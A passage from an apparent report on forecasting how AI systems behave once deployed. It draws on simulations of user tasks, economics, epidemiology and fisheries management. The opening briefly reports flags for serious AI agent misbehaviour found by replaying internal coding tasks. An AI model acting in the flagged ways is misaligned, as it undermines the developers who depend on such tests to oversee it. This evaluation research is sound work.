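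To test realism, a third model saw a real and a simulated version of the same task and had to say which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Invented responses can look realistic and still be wrong, so it matters more that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often in simulations of its own tasks as it had in reality. Access to the original task helps less the more the new agent's approach differs from the old one's.

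OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a later simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is much more capable, especially at finding and exploiting security flaws. If employees start giving it more ambitious tasks, the comparison will be a weaker guide to how it behaves on them.

Outside evaluators usually have no access to a company's conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the chatbot forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Forecasts based on WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Conversations this old may work this well because most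 of the tracked categories are broad chat behaviours that have been possible since the first chatbots. No one has yet made the same comparison for agents using public data.

Sample size limits what any such simulation can find. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one message in 200,000. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Detecting a new kind of failure takes more than one example. Williams and colleagues assume their search finds anything that occurs at least 10 times, which for 700,000 conversations covers behaviour more common than about one in 35,000. Evaluators could sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for this afterwards, but that wouldn't reveal a failure that only a new ability makes possible.

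### Simulated users who react

To include people's reactions, a simulation needs users whose later behaviour depends on what the system has done. Researchers who study recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a person sees, build such users from simple rules. Suppose viewers click on 12% of sensational videos and 8% of ordinary ones. Replaying old records would favour the sensational ones. Suppose also that each sensational video makes a viewer 1% less likely to click on the next. Over 100 recommendations, the viewer then clicks on 7.6 sensational videos on average, compared with 8 ordinary ones. If the effect is only 0.5%, the viewer clicks on 9.5 sensational videos, which is more than the 8 ordinary ones.

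The simulation can't determine which figure is right, but it shows that the choice depends on whether the effect is above or below about 0.9%. The company then knows what to measure, perhaps with an experiment like Google's on advertisements. RecSim, a 2019 platform for building simulated users of recommender systems, has a similar purpose. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) explains that RecSim's creators imitate particular aspects of users' behaviour so that developers can compare methods under controlled conditions. The creators don't expect anyone to deploy a recommender trained in RecSim in a live product.

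Conversations are too varied to simulate with simple rules, so evaluators now often have a language model play the user. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) notes that researchers had rarely compared these simulated users with real people. Two later studies made this comparison using τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline while a language model plays the customer. Software checks whether the agent made the right changes to the company's database.

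Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Most general-purpose models made the agent's job easier, with success rates as high as 77.8%. These simulated customers tended to give all the details at once and to go along with the agent's mistakes. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's.

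Better models weren't reliably better at simulating customers. On a 100-point index of resemblance to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. When Zhou and colleagues instructed one model to behave more like the people in their study, its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The software that checks for success was also unreliable. People judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the software marked as failures.

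In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the agent the same and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, a gap that could be mistaken for a difference between two agents. They then compared simulated customers with people on 18 retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. The agent succeeded 50% of the time with simulated customers and 45.2% with Americans. These averages are close because errors in opposite directions cancelled. On tasks where the agent had succeeded in 60% of simulated conversations, it succeeded in 39.0% of conversations with people. On tasks where it had always failed in simulation, it succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with people.

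Part of this last difference probably comes from how the hardest tasks were chosen. Seshadri and colleagues picked tasks that the agent had failed in all five simulated attempts, but an agent with a true success rate of 30% on a task has a 17% chance of failing it five times in a row. The agent would probably have done somewhat better in new simulated attempts at those tasks.

The simulated customers also represented some people better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap between its success rates with simulated and real customers, averaged across difficulty levels, was 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A company that tested only with simulated customers would not see that its agent served one group worse.

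Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users to compare many agents cheaply and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks. If the agents rank in the same order both times, the simulation was good enough for choosing between them, even if it exaggerated every success rate. A company that needs the actual success rate still has to rely on the tests with people.

Even the people in these studies were playing a role, and each conversation gave them little time to learn to work around the agent's weaknesses. The studies therefore show only how well simulated users match people's immediate reactions. Simulating long-term deployment feedback requires evidence that simulated users adapt as real customers do over several months.

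### A simulated market for benchmarks

Dave and colleagues simulate organisations as well as users. Their model has six AI companies, an evaluator that publishes benchmark scores, a regulator, the media, four types of funder and 51 groups of consumers. Each run lasts 40 simulated months. Language models decide how the companies invest, whom the funders support and when the regulator steps in, while fixed rules determine scores and consumers' choices. Another version uses rules for all the decisions.

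Dave and colleagues simulated what happens when an evaluator keeps its benchmark questions secret. Secrecy should make scores more accurate, because companies can't train for questions they haven't seen. For each of 13 simulated benchmarks, they measured the gap between the published score and how well the same company's AI served the consumers who most needed the skills tested. Making every benchmark private narrowed the gap on ten and widened it on three, including one for clinical reasoning.

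This happens because a private set of questions may not measure quite the same skills as the public one. Suppose a company's AI scores 50 on knowledge and 70 on reasoning. If the public version of a medical benchmark weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35%, the AI scores 57. If the private version weights them equally, it scores 60, although it is no better at medicine. In the simulation, companies had invested more in reasoning because most of the benchmarks rewarded it. When Dave and colleagues applied the private weights to the companies' abilities at the end of a run, they got the direction right for all 13 benchmarks. They got three wrong when they used the abilities from the start, because that calculation left out how the companies had responded to the benchmarks.

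The simulation can show that this effect follows from the assumptions and under what conditions it disappears. When the private questions had the same weights as the public ones, no benchmark's gap widened consistently. When the initial set of benchmarks included one for specialist knowledge, clinical reasoning was no longer an exception in the runs with rule-based companies. The versions with language models and with fixed rules agreed on the direction for 12 of the 13 benchmarks, but both used the same scoring rules, so their agreement doesn't test those rules. Whether a real benchmark behaves this way depends on its weights, which Dave and colleagues didn't measure. They call the simulation a "hypothesis generator" and make no prediction about real markets.

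Game theory could go further in one respect, by proving that companies would have no reason to depart from a pattern of behaviour or finding a scoring rule that gives them no incentive to game the test. But with this many organisations and benchmarks over 40 months, the equations can't practically be solved. System dynamics, which models a system as stocks and flows that affect one another, makes feedback loops easy to see. But it works with totals, such as the industry's overall spending on safety, so it can't show one company gaining on another.

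Where observational data exists, it would be better evidence than any of these models. Researchers could study what happened when evaluators moved from MMLU, a widely used benchmark of general knowledge, to the later MMLU-Pro. They would see the scores, but not the companies' true abilities, how the companies divided their research budgets, or how they would have behaved if the old benchmark had stayed in use.

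## How economics and epidemiology model responses to a policy

Economists and epidemiologists often forecast the effects of a policy that nobody has tried. People respond to taxes and vaccination campaigns as they do to AI systems, so both fields have long had to deal with feedback. Economists try to learn why people act as they do and use that to predict how they would act under new rules. Epidemiologists study how treating one person changes the risk to others. Both also run experiments that measure effects on untreated people.

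### When past records are enough

In 1953 the economist Jacob Marschak asked when a forecast needs more than past records. Heckman (1999) explains Marschak's answer in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*. A government that wants to repeat an old policy can look up what happened last time and adjust for whatever else has changed. A government considering a policy it has never tried needs to know how people choose, and also needs some past variation that resembles the new policy.

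Marschak's example was a new sales tax. Suppose people buy 120 − 2*P* units of a good when they pay a price *P*, and producers supply 2*P* units when they receive *P*. With no tax, the price is 30 and sales are 60. If the government adds a tax of 50%, buyers pay one and a half times what producers receive. Supply then equals demand when producers receive 24 and buyers pay 36, and sales fall to 48.

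The government has no data on the tax, but it can learn how buyers react to prices from years when bad harvests raised them. Its forecast works if buyers treat a price rise caused by a tax like any other. Heckman points out that this would not work for a tax rate that changed at random, because the records would contain no evidence of how people behave under that kind of uncertainty.

Marschak also noticed that some decisions require less knowledge than others. To work out how a given price rise affects consumers, the government needs the demand curve but not the supply curve. Similarly, evaluators require less knowledge if they need only an upper limit on how far the data will move.

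### The Lucas critique

Sometimes a policy changes the relation that the forecast depends on. Suppose output is 0.5% above normal for each percentage point by which inflation exceeds what people expect. People have expected 2% inflation for years, so output was 0.5% above normal in years when inflation was 3%, and 0.5% below when it was 1%. An economist who fits a line to these records will predict that 5% inflation raises output to 1.5% above normal.

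The prediction is right in the first year of the new policy, but then people begin to expect higher inflation. If the gap between expected inflation and 5% halves each year, the gain falls to 0.75% in the second year and about 0.4% in the third, and it disappears once people expect 5%. The economist estimated the line correctly, but only for people who expected 2% inflation.

Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, made this objection to the large statistical models economists then used to compare government policies. The models treated the economy's next state as a fixed function of its present state, the policy and chance. Lucas argued that this function summarises people's decisions, which depend partly on their forecasts of what the government will do. The parameters describing their behaviour therefore depend on the policy, much as the data in performative prediction depend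 on the model. He accepted that the models forecast well in the short term, but denied that this showed how well they could compare policies.

The size of the response can change as well. In Lucas's own model, a seller who sees the price of his goods rise can't tell whether his goods have become more valuable or all prices have gone up. He treats a fraction

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

of any unexpected rise as a real gain and produces more because of it. Here τ² is the variance of prices between markets, and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If the two are equal, the fraction is one half. If a government that relies on surprises makes σ² four times as large, the fraction falls to one fifth. Each further surprise then has less effect than the records suggest.

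Responses also depend on how long people think a policy will last. Lucas examined forecasts of the effect of a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. The forecasts assumed companies would expect the credit to be permanent, but governments often use such credits briefly to stimulate a weak economy. A company that expects the credit to end has a reason to buy now. Lucas calculated that if the credit was typically absent for five years and then available for one, introducing it would increase the capital companies wanted by about 4.5 times as much as the forecasts implied. He presented this as an order of magnitude, and expected the true ratio to be somewhat smaller because companies adjust gradually.

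A pilot of an AI system can give misleading results for the same reason. Hospital staff who know a trial will end in three months are unlikely to reorganise their work around the software, while users who expect to lose a free tool may use it more than they otherwise would.

Lucas concluded that economists could predict people's responses only to rules that those people know and understand. When a government acts without any announced pattern, people learn the new rule gradually and unsystematically, so outsiders can't forecast what they will do. Tests of decision systems have the same limit, so a model of how loan applicants adapt to a cut-off is easier to defend if the lender publishes the cut-off than if applicants have to guess it.

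The critique doesn't show how large the problem is in any particular case. Lucas thought the problem helped explain why economists had to keep re-estimating their models, but Heckman describes the evidence for this as controversial. The supply shocks of the 1970s definitely disturbed the estimated relations, and those shocks were outside drift, not a response to the policies economists were trying to evaluate.

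### Structural models

Economists responded by building structural models. They estimate people's preferences and constraints, rather than how output follows inflation, and then calculate what the same people would do under a different policy. Attanasio (2018), in *Structural Modelling in Policymaking*, lists three uses for such models in evaluation: explaining why a policy had the effects it did, forecasting the effects of a changed policy or a new setting, and combining evidence from several studies.

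The earlier example of the lender with a cut-off of 60 was a small structural model. A loan was worth £1,000 to each applicant and raising a score by one point cost £100, so applicants would pay for up to 10 points. If the lender offered larger loans worth £2,000 to each applicant, the model would predict that they'd pay for up to 20. This forecast doesn't require data on the larger loans, because it assumes that a point would still cost £100.

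That cost might change. If far more applicants want extra points, a company may start selling an easy way to get them for £50 a point, and applicants would then pay for up to 40 points. Preferences can change too, for instance when a practice that people regarded as cheating becomes normal.

More data of the same kind sometimes can't settle which explanation of people's behaviour is right. Suppose the lender's records show only that applicants raise their scores by up to 10 points. A benefit of £1,000 and a cost of £100 per point would explain this, but so would a benefit of £500 and a cost of £50 per point. If the lender then charges a fee of £250 for each loan, applicants will pay for up to 7.5 points under the first explanation and up to 5 under the second. Economists call this an identification problem, and Heckman stresses that when an assumption is just enough to produce a single answer,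 no test on the same data can check it. The lender could find out which explanation is right by asking what the points cost, or by trying the fee on a few applicants.

Heckman judged in 1999 that the empirical record of structural models was "at best, mixed". Economic data had not yielded many stable parameters, and many economists didn't find the estimates credible. Grossman reports in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* that Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon raised a further objection, that the strategy proposed by Lucas and Thomas Sargent is open to Lucas's own critique. Grossman proposes modelling the government's choices as well. A lender, for example, chooses its cut-off partly in response to what applicants have done, and applicants may foresee that the cut-off will change.

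An economist who uses a structural model has to state these assumptions, so others can argue with them. Someone who extends a past trend also assumes something about behaviour, which is that the policy won't change it.

### Jobs taken from other people

Even a randomised trial can give the wrong answer if treating one person affects another. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, studied a French programme in which private agencies gave intensive help to unemployed people under 30 who had at least a two-year degree. The usual trial would compare people offered this help with others looking for work in the same town. But if the town has a fixed number of vacancies, anyone who gets a job because of the programme takes it from someone else, so the trial would show a benefit even though no more people were employed.

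To detect this, the researchers randomised first by area and then by person. They sorted 235 local job markets into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly assigned one area to each of five levels, offering the programme to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible people. They then randomly chose which eligible people in each area would get the offer. The areas with no programme show what happens to job-seekers when nobody around them gets the extra help.

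Eight months later, a survey asked about their jobs. These are the differences among people who hadn't been working when the trial began, in percentage points:

| Comparison | Fixed-term job of six months or more | Any stable job |
|---|---|---|
| People offered help, against others in the same areas | +2.3 | +2.5 |
| People not offered help, against people in areas with no programme | −1.3 | −2.1 |
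| People offered help, against people in areas with no programme | +1.0 | +0.4 |

The last row is the sum of the other two. The ordinary comparison gives a gain of 2.5 points in stable jobs, but most of that gap comes from losses among people who weren't offered help. Those losses are uncertain. The figure of 2.1 is significant only at the 10% level, and the figure of 1.3 could easily be due to chance.

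Even with 235 areas, the trial also couldn't show whether displacement grew as more people received the offer, because the share of young job-seekers in the programme varied too little between areas. Only 43% of the unemployed people offered help took it up, and eligible people made up on average only 19% of the young job-seekers they might compete with. Between areas with 25% and 75% of eligible people assigned, the share of all young job-seekers who were offered the programme therefore differed by only 9.5 percentage points, and the share who used it by about 4.

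Other results fit the idea that people were competing for scarce jobs. Displacement was greater in weak job markets and among people who competed mainly with other graduates. It was also greater for men, which the researchers hadn't expected and couldn't explain. J-PAL's *job placement and displacement* (2013), a summary from a research network that promotes randomised trials of social policy, adds that the programme did not raise long-term employment. Crépon and colleagues had no data on job-seekers who weren't eligible, some of whom may also have missed out on jobs that went to people in the programme.

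The restaurant-booking assistant has the same structure. A user with five bookings does better than a diner with none, partly because the user has taken the other diner's table. An assistant that writes job applications could pass a randomised trial in the same way, since its users may get more interviews only by displacing other applicants.

### What a vaccine does for other people

Vaccinating some people usually benefits others. In 1991 the epidemiologists Halloran and Struchiner set out comparisons that separate the effects. A vaccine's direct effect is the difference in risk between vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the same population. The indirect effect is the difference in risk between unvaccinated people in a population with a vaccination programme and similar people in a population without one. The total effect compares vaccinated people in the first population with unvaccinated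 people in the second, so it includes both effects. In the French trial, the direct effect on stable jobs was 2.5 points, the indirect effect was −2.1, and the total was 0.4.

A trial that randomises individuals in one population measures only the direct effect. Suppose it finds that a vaccine prevents 80% of infections, and that each case of the disease would infect two others if nobody were vaccinated. When a fraction *c* of people are vaccinated, each case infects on average

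*R* = 2 × (1 − 0.8*c*)

others. An outbreak shrinks when *R* is below 1, so when coverage is above 62.5%. At 50% coverage *R* is 1.2, and ten cases lead to about 25 new ones in the fifth round of infection. At 75% it is 0.8, and ten cases lead to about three.

That threshold depends partly on how many people each case would infect without vaccination, which the trial doesn't measure. If each case would infect three people instead of two, the same vaccine with the same trial result needs 83% coverage. The number of people infected depends on how people mix and how the disease spreads between them, and epidemiologists have to estimate it from outbreaks.

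*R* corresponds to the loop gain, so the total number of cases rises steeply as *R* approaches 1. Including itself, one imported case leads to a total of 5 cases at 75% coverage and 25 at 65%.

### The cholera trial in Matlab

A trial in Matlab, a rural area of Bangladesh, shows how much an individual comparison can leave out. In the 1980s researchers gave women and children one of two cholera vaccines or a placebo, chosen at random for each person. Ali, Emch and colleagues (2005), in *Herd Immunity Conferred by Killed Oral Cholera Vaccines in Bangladesh*, later reanalysed the first year of results according to how many of the eligible people in each cluster of homes had been vaccinated:

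| Vaccine coverage | Cases per 1,000 people given placebo | Cases per 1,000 people vaccinated | Reduction in risk within the cluster group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 28% | 7.01 | 2.66 | 62% |
| 28–35% | 5.87 | 2.47 | 58% |
| 36–40% | 4.72 | 1.57 | 67% |
| 41–50% | 4.65 | 2.25 | 52% |
| Above 50% | 1.47 | 1.27 | 14% |

In the clusters with the highest coverage, vaccinated people had only 14% less cholera than placebo recipients. But placebo recipients in those clusters had 79% less cholera than placebo recipients in the clusters with the lowest coverage. If the low-coverage clusters stand in for places with no programme, the total effect on vaccinated people was an 82% reduction in cholera. The programme's success had almost eliminated the difference between the two groups in the high-coverage clusters, so comparing only those groups would suggest that the vaccine hardly worked. Similarly,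 a useful hospital model can look inaccurate once staff act on its warnings.

The comparison between clusters is weaker than the comparison within them. The trial assigned the vaccine at random, but a cluster's coverage also depended on how many people chose to take part. Clusters where more people joined may also have had cleaner water or better-educated families. Ali and colleagues adjusted for recorded differences but couldn't adjust for unrecorded ones. Having vaccinated people around them should also lower the risk for both groups by roughly the same proportion, which wouldn't explain the fall from 62% to 14%. Chance or differences between the clusters probably contributed.

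### Experiments that include the effects on others

The simplest remedy is a cluster-randomised trial, in which researchers assign whole villages, schools or hospital wards to a treatment. Everyone in a treated village lives with the programme's effects on other people, so comparing villages measures direct and indirect effects together. The method assumes that little of the programme's effect spreads from one village to the next. Crépon and colleagues had to make this assumption about their 235 areas. They supported it with a survey in which only 17% of eligible people who had found a job had needed to move for it.

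The main drawback of randomising villages rather than individuals is that the estimate is less precise. People in the same village resemble one another, so an extra person from the same village provides less information than one from another village. If each village has *m* people and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, the variance of the estimate rises by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 100 people per village and a correlation of only 0.05, that factor is about 6, so a trial with 10,000 people is about as precise as one that randomises 1,700 individuals.

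The French design also varies the share of people treated in each group, so it is called a saturation design. It can separate direct from indirect effects and, in principle, show how both change as a programme grows. A company that tests an assistant on 5% of a city's diners could use this design to learn whether the result would hold at 50%. But the design needs many groups at each share, and it doesn't show a trend if the shares don't differ enough in practice, as happened in France.

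When there is only one market, researchers can run a switchback experiment, in which they switch the whole market between two policies at randomly chosen times. Delivery and ride-hailing companies, including DoorDash and Lyft, use these experiments to test the algorithms that set prices or match drivers with customers. If a company gave a new matching algorithm to half of its customers, the algorithm might serve them faster by taking drivers away from the other half. Switching everyone in the city at once avoids comparing two groups that compete for the same drivers.

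A switchback experiment assumes that the effects of one period fade before the next begins. Drivers sent across the city at 5.55 will still be there at 6.05, after the company has switched to the other algorithm. The company can discard the first few minutes of each period or make the periods longer, but longer periods mean fewer comparisons. Two weeks allow 336 hourly periods and only 14 daily ones. No two-week experiment would capture changes that take months, such as drivers moving house or users learning to ignore advertisements. Customers who notice that a low price lasts only an hour may hurry to order, as Lucas's companies did with a temporary tax credit.

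Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) used a similar design to test predictive policing in Los Angeles. They randomly chose whether each day's patrols would follow maps from an algorithm or from the police's own analysts. They reported that patrols using the algorithm's maps reduced crime, while patrols using the analysts' maps had no significant effect. Some of the researchers had founded PredPol, which sold the algorithm. Randomizing by day allows a fair comparison of the maps' immediate effects, but Monday's patrols can change both Tuesday's crime and the records used for later forecasts. The runaway loop that Ensign and colleagues described takes far longer than a day to develop, so this experiment couldn't have detected it.

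### What carries over to AI systems

Researchers have already brought several of these methods to AI, including the cluster-randomised trials that van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend for clinical models. The theory of strategic classification that Podimata reviews is structural in the economists' sense, because it derives applicants' behaviour from benefits and costs. Miller and colleagues fit a model of the population's response before they choose a predictor, which is the same order used in a structural forecast.

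These methods work best where a company has records of how people responded to similar changes, like Marschak's price variation. A lender that has changed its cut-off several times can see how applicants responded, so predicting their response to another such change takes little extrapolation. OpenAI's replay of old conversations is close to looking up what happened last time. An assistant that can run a company's accounts unattended is more like the random tax, because there is no past variation, known cost or known preference from which to calculate what people will ask it to do.

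Data on bystanders are harder to get than data on users. Health services count cholera cases among people who weren't vaccinated, and the French researchers could survey job-seekers who weren't offered help. A company's logs cover only its own customers, so they omit the diner who couldn't find a table and the applicant who lost an interview to someone with better software. To measure those effects, the company would need the cooperation of restaurants and employers, or of a public body that already collects such records.

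General-purpose chatbots are also hard to study in trials by area. Companies often release them in many countries at once, which leaves no places without access to compare, and users everywhere share tricks online within hours. A company could instead release a system first to randomly chosen employers or cities and vary the share of people who get access in each. The results would come in time to inform the decision to offer the system to everyone, though not the decision to begin the limited release.

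## How fisheries and crop regulation test a rule in advance

Fishing changes how many fish are left to breed, and planting a crop that kills insects changes which insects survive. Fisheries managers and crop regulators know this in advance, so they assess both their first decision and how they will adjust later. Some fisheries managers simulate how a rule for raising and lowering the catch would work over decades before they adopt it. When American regulators approve an insect-resistant crop, they also require a plan to slow the spread of resistant insects.

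### A fixed catch and a rule for changing it

Suppose a stock contains 1,000 tonnes of fish, and managers believe it grows by 10% a year before fishing. A catch of 100 tonnes a year would then keep it at 1,000 tonnes. If it grows by only 5%, the same catch exhausts it in the 15th year.

The managers could instead survey the fish every year and allow a catch of 20% of whatever they find above 500 tonnes. With an accurate survey, the first year's catch is still 100 tonnes, but later catches depend on what happens to the stock:

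| True situation | Catch fixed at 100 tonnes | Catch set by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10%, accurate survey | Stock stays at 1,000 tonnes | Stock stays at 1,000 tonnes, catch at 100 |
| Growth of 5%, accurate survey | Stock runs out in the 15th year | Stock falls towards 667 tonnes, catch towards 33 |
| Growth of 5%, survey 20% too high | Stock runs out in the 15th year | Stock falls towards 526 tonnes, catch towards 26 |

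The managers don't need to know the true growth rate to use this rule, because each survey includes the effect of earlier catches. They can assess the rule once and keep using it, even though the catch it allows changes every year. Software that blocks an AI model's updates once they have changed too many answers works the same way, as do the change plans that regulators sometimes approve for medical devices.

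The rule can still fail because it has no effect on unreported catch. If fishers take another 30 tonnes a year without reporting it, the slow-growing stock runs out after about 54 years, decades after the legal catch has fallen to zero.

### Simulating the rule

Fisheries scientists call this kind of test management strategy evaluation. Punt, Butterworth and colleagues (2014), in *Management strategy evaluation*, describe how to do it well. Analysts first build several operating models, each of which is a complete simulated fishery. The models differ on whatever scientists are unsure about, such as how many young fish survive in a typical year, or whether the fish belong to one breeding population or two. A simulated year then has five steps:

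1. The operating model contains a true number of fish of each age.
2. The software generates the survey and catch data that managers would receive, including realistic errors.
3. The rule turns those data into a catch limit.
4. Simulated fishers take that catch, or somewhat more if the analysts expect people to exceed the limit.
5. The model works out how many fish survive and breed, which gives the true number for the next year.

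The simulation covers at least one or two generations of fish, and analysts repeat it many times with different random errors. They ran 100 simulations per scenario for bowhead whales, which can live for more than a century, and 10,000 for Pacific sardine. The test is dynamic because each catch limit affects the fish that later surveys count.

Analysts then run every candidate rule on every operating model. They use the same random numbers each time, so no rule looks better just because it had a run of good years. One requirement might be that the stock has at most a 5% chance each year of falling below 20% of its unfished size. Some rules that meet this requirement allow larger catches, and others keep catches steadier. Punt and colleagues know of no case in which managers chose a rule by combining these goals into a single score, because managers want to see what they would be giving up.

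In the past, scientists often projected a fish stock's future size by assuming a constant catch. Punt and colleagues point out that this overestimates the risk, because managers would reduce the catch if they saw the stock falling. Testing an AI system as though its developers would never respond to a problem similarly overestimates the risk, but only if the developers would notice the problem and act on it.

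### Where the simulations go wrong

The rule for Pacific sardine had much the same form as the one in the example. From 1998 to 2012, the catch in American waters was

(biomass − 150,000 tonnes) × fraction × 0.87,

with a maximum of 200,000 tonnes. Biomass was the estimated weight of fish aged one or older, and 0.87 was the share of the stock in American waters. The fraction rose from 5% to 15% with the sea temperature at a pier in California, because temperature affects how well sardines breed. With a biomass of one million tonnes and a fraction of 10%, the catch was about 74,000 tonnes.

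In 2013, scientists reported that the temperature at the pier no longer followed the temperature offshore. Their simulations had assumed a relation that later changed. The rule could correct for a fall in the number of sardines but not for this change, so managers had to revise it.

Punt and colleagues discuss Kraak and colleagues' criticism that analysts often choose arbitrarily which uncertainties to simulate. Scientists working on southern bluefin tuna, for example, did not at first consider that countries had underreported their past catches. Running more simulations reduces random error but doesn't correct such an omission, because every run leaves out the same thing. Punt and colleagues therefore advise against requiring a very small risk, such as a 0.1% chance of overfishing each year, because simulations estimate such probabilities poorly.

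Shortcuts in the simulation can also change the result. Simulating a full stock assessment every year takes a lot of computing, so many analysts instead add random errors to the true number of fish. When the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea compared the two methods in one case, a different rule came out best under each. Only four of the 18 evaluations it later reviewed had simulated the actual assessment.

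Punt and colleagues conclude that the earlier hope of running a rule on "autopilot" for many years was probably mistaken. They still consider simulation the best way to compare rules, but they want regular reviews and an agreed procedure for overriding the rule.

### Southern bluefin tuna

Southern bluefin tuna is one of the most valuable fish in the world, mainly because of demand for sashimi. Catches peaked at about 80,000 tonnes a year in the early 1960s, according to Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share of southern* (2025). By 2010 the total weight of fish old enough to breed was about 5% of its original level.

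The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT), an international body, sets the total catch. It says its decision-making had broken down because scientists disagreed about the state of the stock and members had no agreed way to turn scientific advice into a catch limit. A rule avoided much of this dispute, since countries that disagreed about the number of fish could still agree on how to respond to future data.

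The CCSBT began testing candidate rules in 2002 and adopted one, the Bali Procedure, in 2011. The target was a 70% probability of rebuilding the stock to 20% of its original level by 2035. To meet such a target, analysts adjust a rule's settings until 70% of the simulated futures reach it. The calculated probability therefore depends on which operating models they include and how much weight they give each one.

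CCSBT's *Bali Procedure (2011-2020)* reports that the stock reached about 20% of its original level in 2020. By then an aerial survey of young tuna, one of the rule's inputs, had ended, so the CCSBT had to test a new rule. This rule, the Cape Town Procedure, has set catch limits since 2021. Its target is a 50% probability of the stock reaching 30% of its original level by 2035, and it also keeps the older target. The limit changes every three years by 100 to 3,000 tonnes.

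The new rule uses three kinds of data. Fishing boats record how many tuna they catch for a given amount of effort. Scientists take tissue samples from two-year-old fish, release the fish and see how many turn up in later catches. To estimate the number of adults, they count the parent-offspring pairs in their samples, since such pairs are harder to find in a larger population.

In 2026 CCSBT estimated the stock at 28% of its original level, with a range of 21% to 37%, up from 23% in 2023. It now expects the stock to reach 30% by 2028, seven years early. In 2027 the catch limit will rise from 20,647 to 23,647 tonnes a year, the largest increase the rule allows.

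The recovery is good evidence that a rule tested in advance can work, but it doesn't show that this rule was better than the alternatives. A permanently low catch might also have rebuilt the stock, though at a greater cost to fishers. The recovery also doesn't show that the simulations were accurate, since the stock recovered well before the target date and a rule that responds to data can succeed even when the forecasts behind it are wrong.

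The rule also depends on countries keeping to their limits. CCSBT (2025) reports that Indonesia exceeded its limit by 457 tonnes in total in 2019 and 2020 and is making up for it with smaller catches until 2026. The excess is about 1% of two years' catch at the 2024–2026 limit, so it is a much smaller threat than the earlier underreporting.

### When the rule stops applying

The CCSBT also decided in advance when to stop trusting its simulations. Under its *Metarules for the Cape Town Procedure*, scientists check every year for "exceptional circumstances", such as missing data, catches above the limit, important new knowledge about the fish, or a measurement outside the range that 95% of the simulations predicted. They assess the whole stock every three years and review the rule every six years. The next review is in 2027.

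The rule sets the catch limit, and the full assessment separately estimates whether the stock has recovered. The rule's success therefore isn't judged from its own calculations, though the two analyses share some data.

When scientists find exceptional circumstances, they judge how serious the problem is before recommending any change to the catch limit. If the limit may be too high, they can treat the rule's figure as a maximum and recommend a cut. In 2012 the aerial survey found very few young tuna, at the edge of the simulated range. The scientists recommended no immediate change because the Bali Procedure had performed well in simulations with few young fish, but they asked for more analysis. In 2026 they declared exceptional circumstances because boats had caught an unusually high number of fish for their effort in 2025. They judged the risk to the stock to be low and kept the planned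 increase in the catch limit.

Even if the simulations are right, each measurement has a 5% chance of falling outside a 95% range and raising an alarm. If scientists check two independent measurements a year for six years, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or 46%. A rule that stopped fishing at every alarm would be impractical, but if scientists decide how to respond, they may explain away a real problem.

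The procedure is meant for large departures from what the simulations covered, and the CCSBT forbids using it for "tinkering" with the catch limit. If members could adjust the limit whenever they disliked it, they would no longer be following the rule they had tested.

### Why a field trial of an insect-resistant crop goes out of date

Bt corn and cotton produce proteins that kill certain insects, using genes from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. A field trial before approval can correctly show that nearly all the pests die. But the few that survive may carry resistance genes and pass them to their offspring. The more widely farmers plant the crop, the more strongly it favours resistant insects.

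The defence the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires relies on how insects inherit resistance. Each insect has two copies of a gene. If one copy in 1,000 is the resistant version and insects mate at random, about one insect in 500 has a single resistant copy and one in a million has two. Nearly all resistant copies are therefore in insects that have only one.

In this strategy, Bt crops produce a high dose of the protein, enough to kill insects with one copy of a resistance gene as well as those with none. Farmers also plant a refuge of ordinary crops nearby, where susceptible insects survive. The rare insect with two copies will then almost certainly mate with one from the refuge, and their offspring, which have one copy each, die on the Bt crop. EPA's *Biopesticides Registration Action Document* (2001) defines a high dose as 25 times the concentration that kills susceptible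 larvae. EPA's scientific advisers suggested that refuges should produce 500 susceptible adults for every insect that survives on the Bt crop.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the dose. Suppose all insects with no resistant copies die on the Bt crop and all insects with two survive. The table gives the number of generations before the share of resistant copies rises from 0.1% to 10%:

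| Share of insects that grow up in the refuge | All insects with one resistant copy die on the Bt crop | 10% of insects with one resistant copy survive |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | About 250 | 13 |
| 5% | About 57 | 5 |

Pink bollworm, a cotton pest, has about five generations a year in Arizona, so 250 generations would take about 50 years and 13 would take less than three. A crop that kills 90% of insects with one copy of the resistance gene may look excellent in a field trial, but with the same refuge it loses its effect almost 20 times faster.

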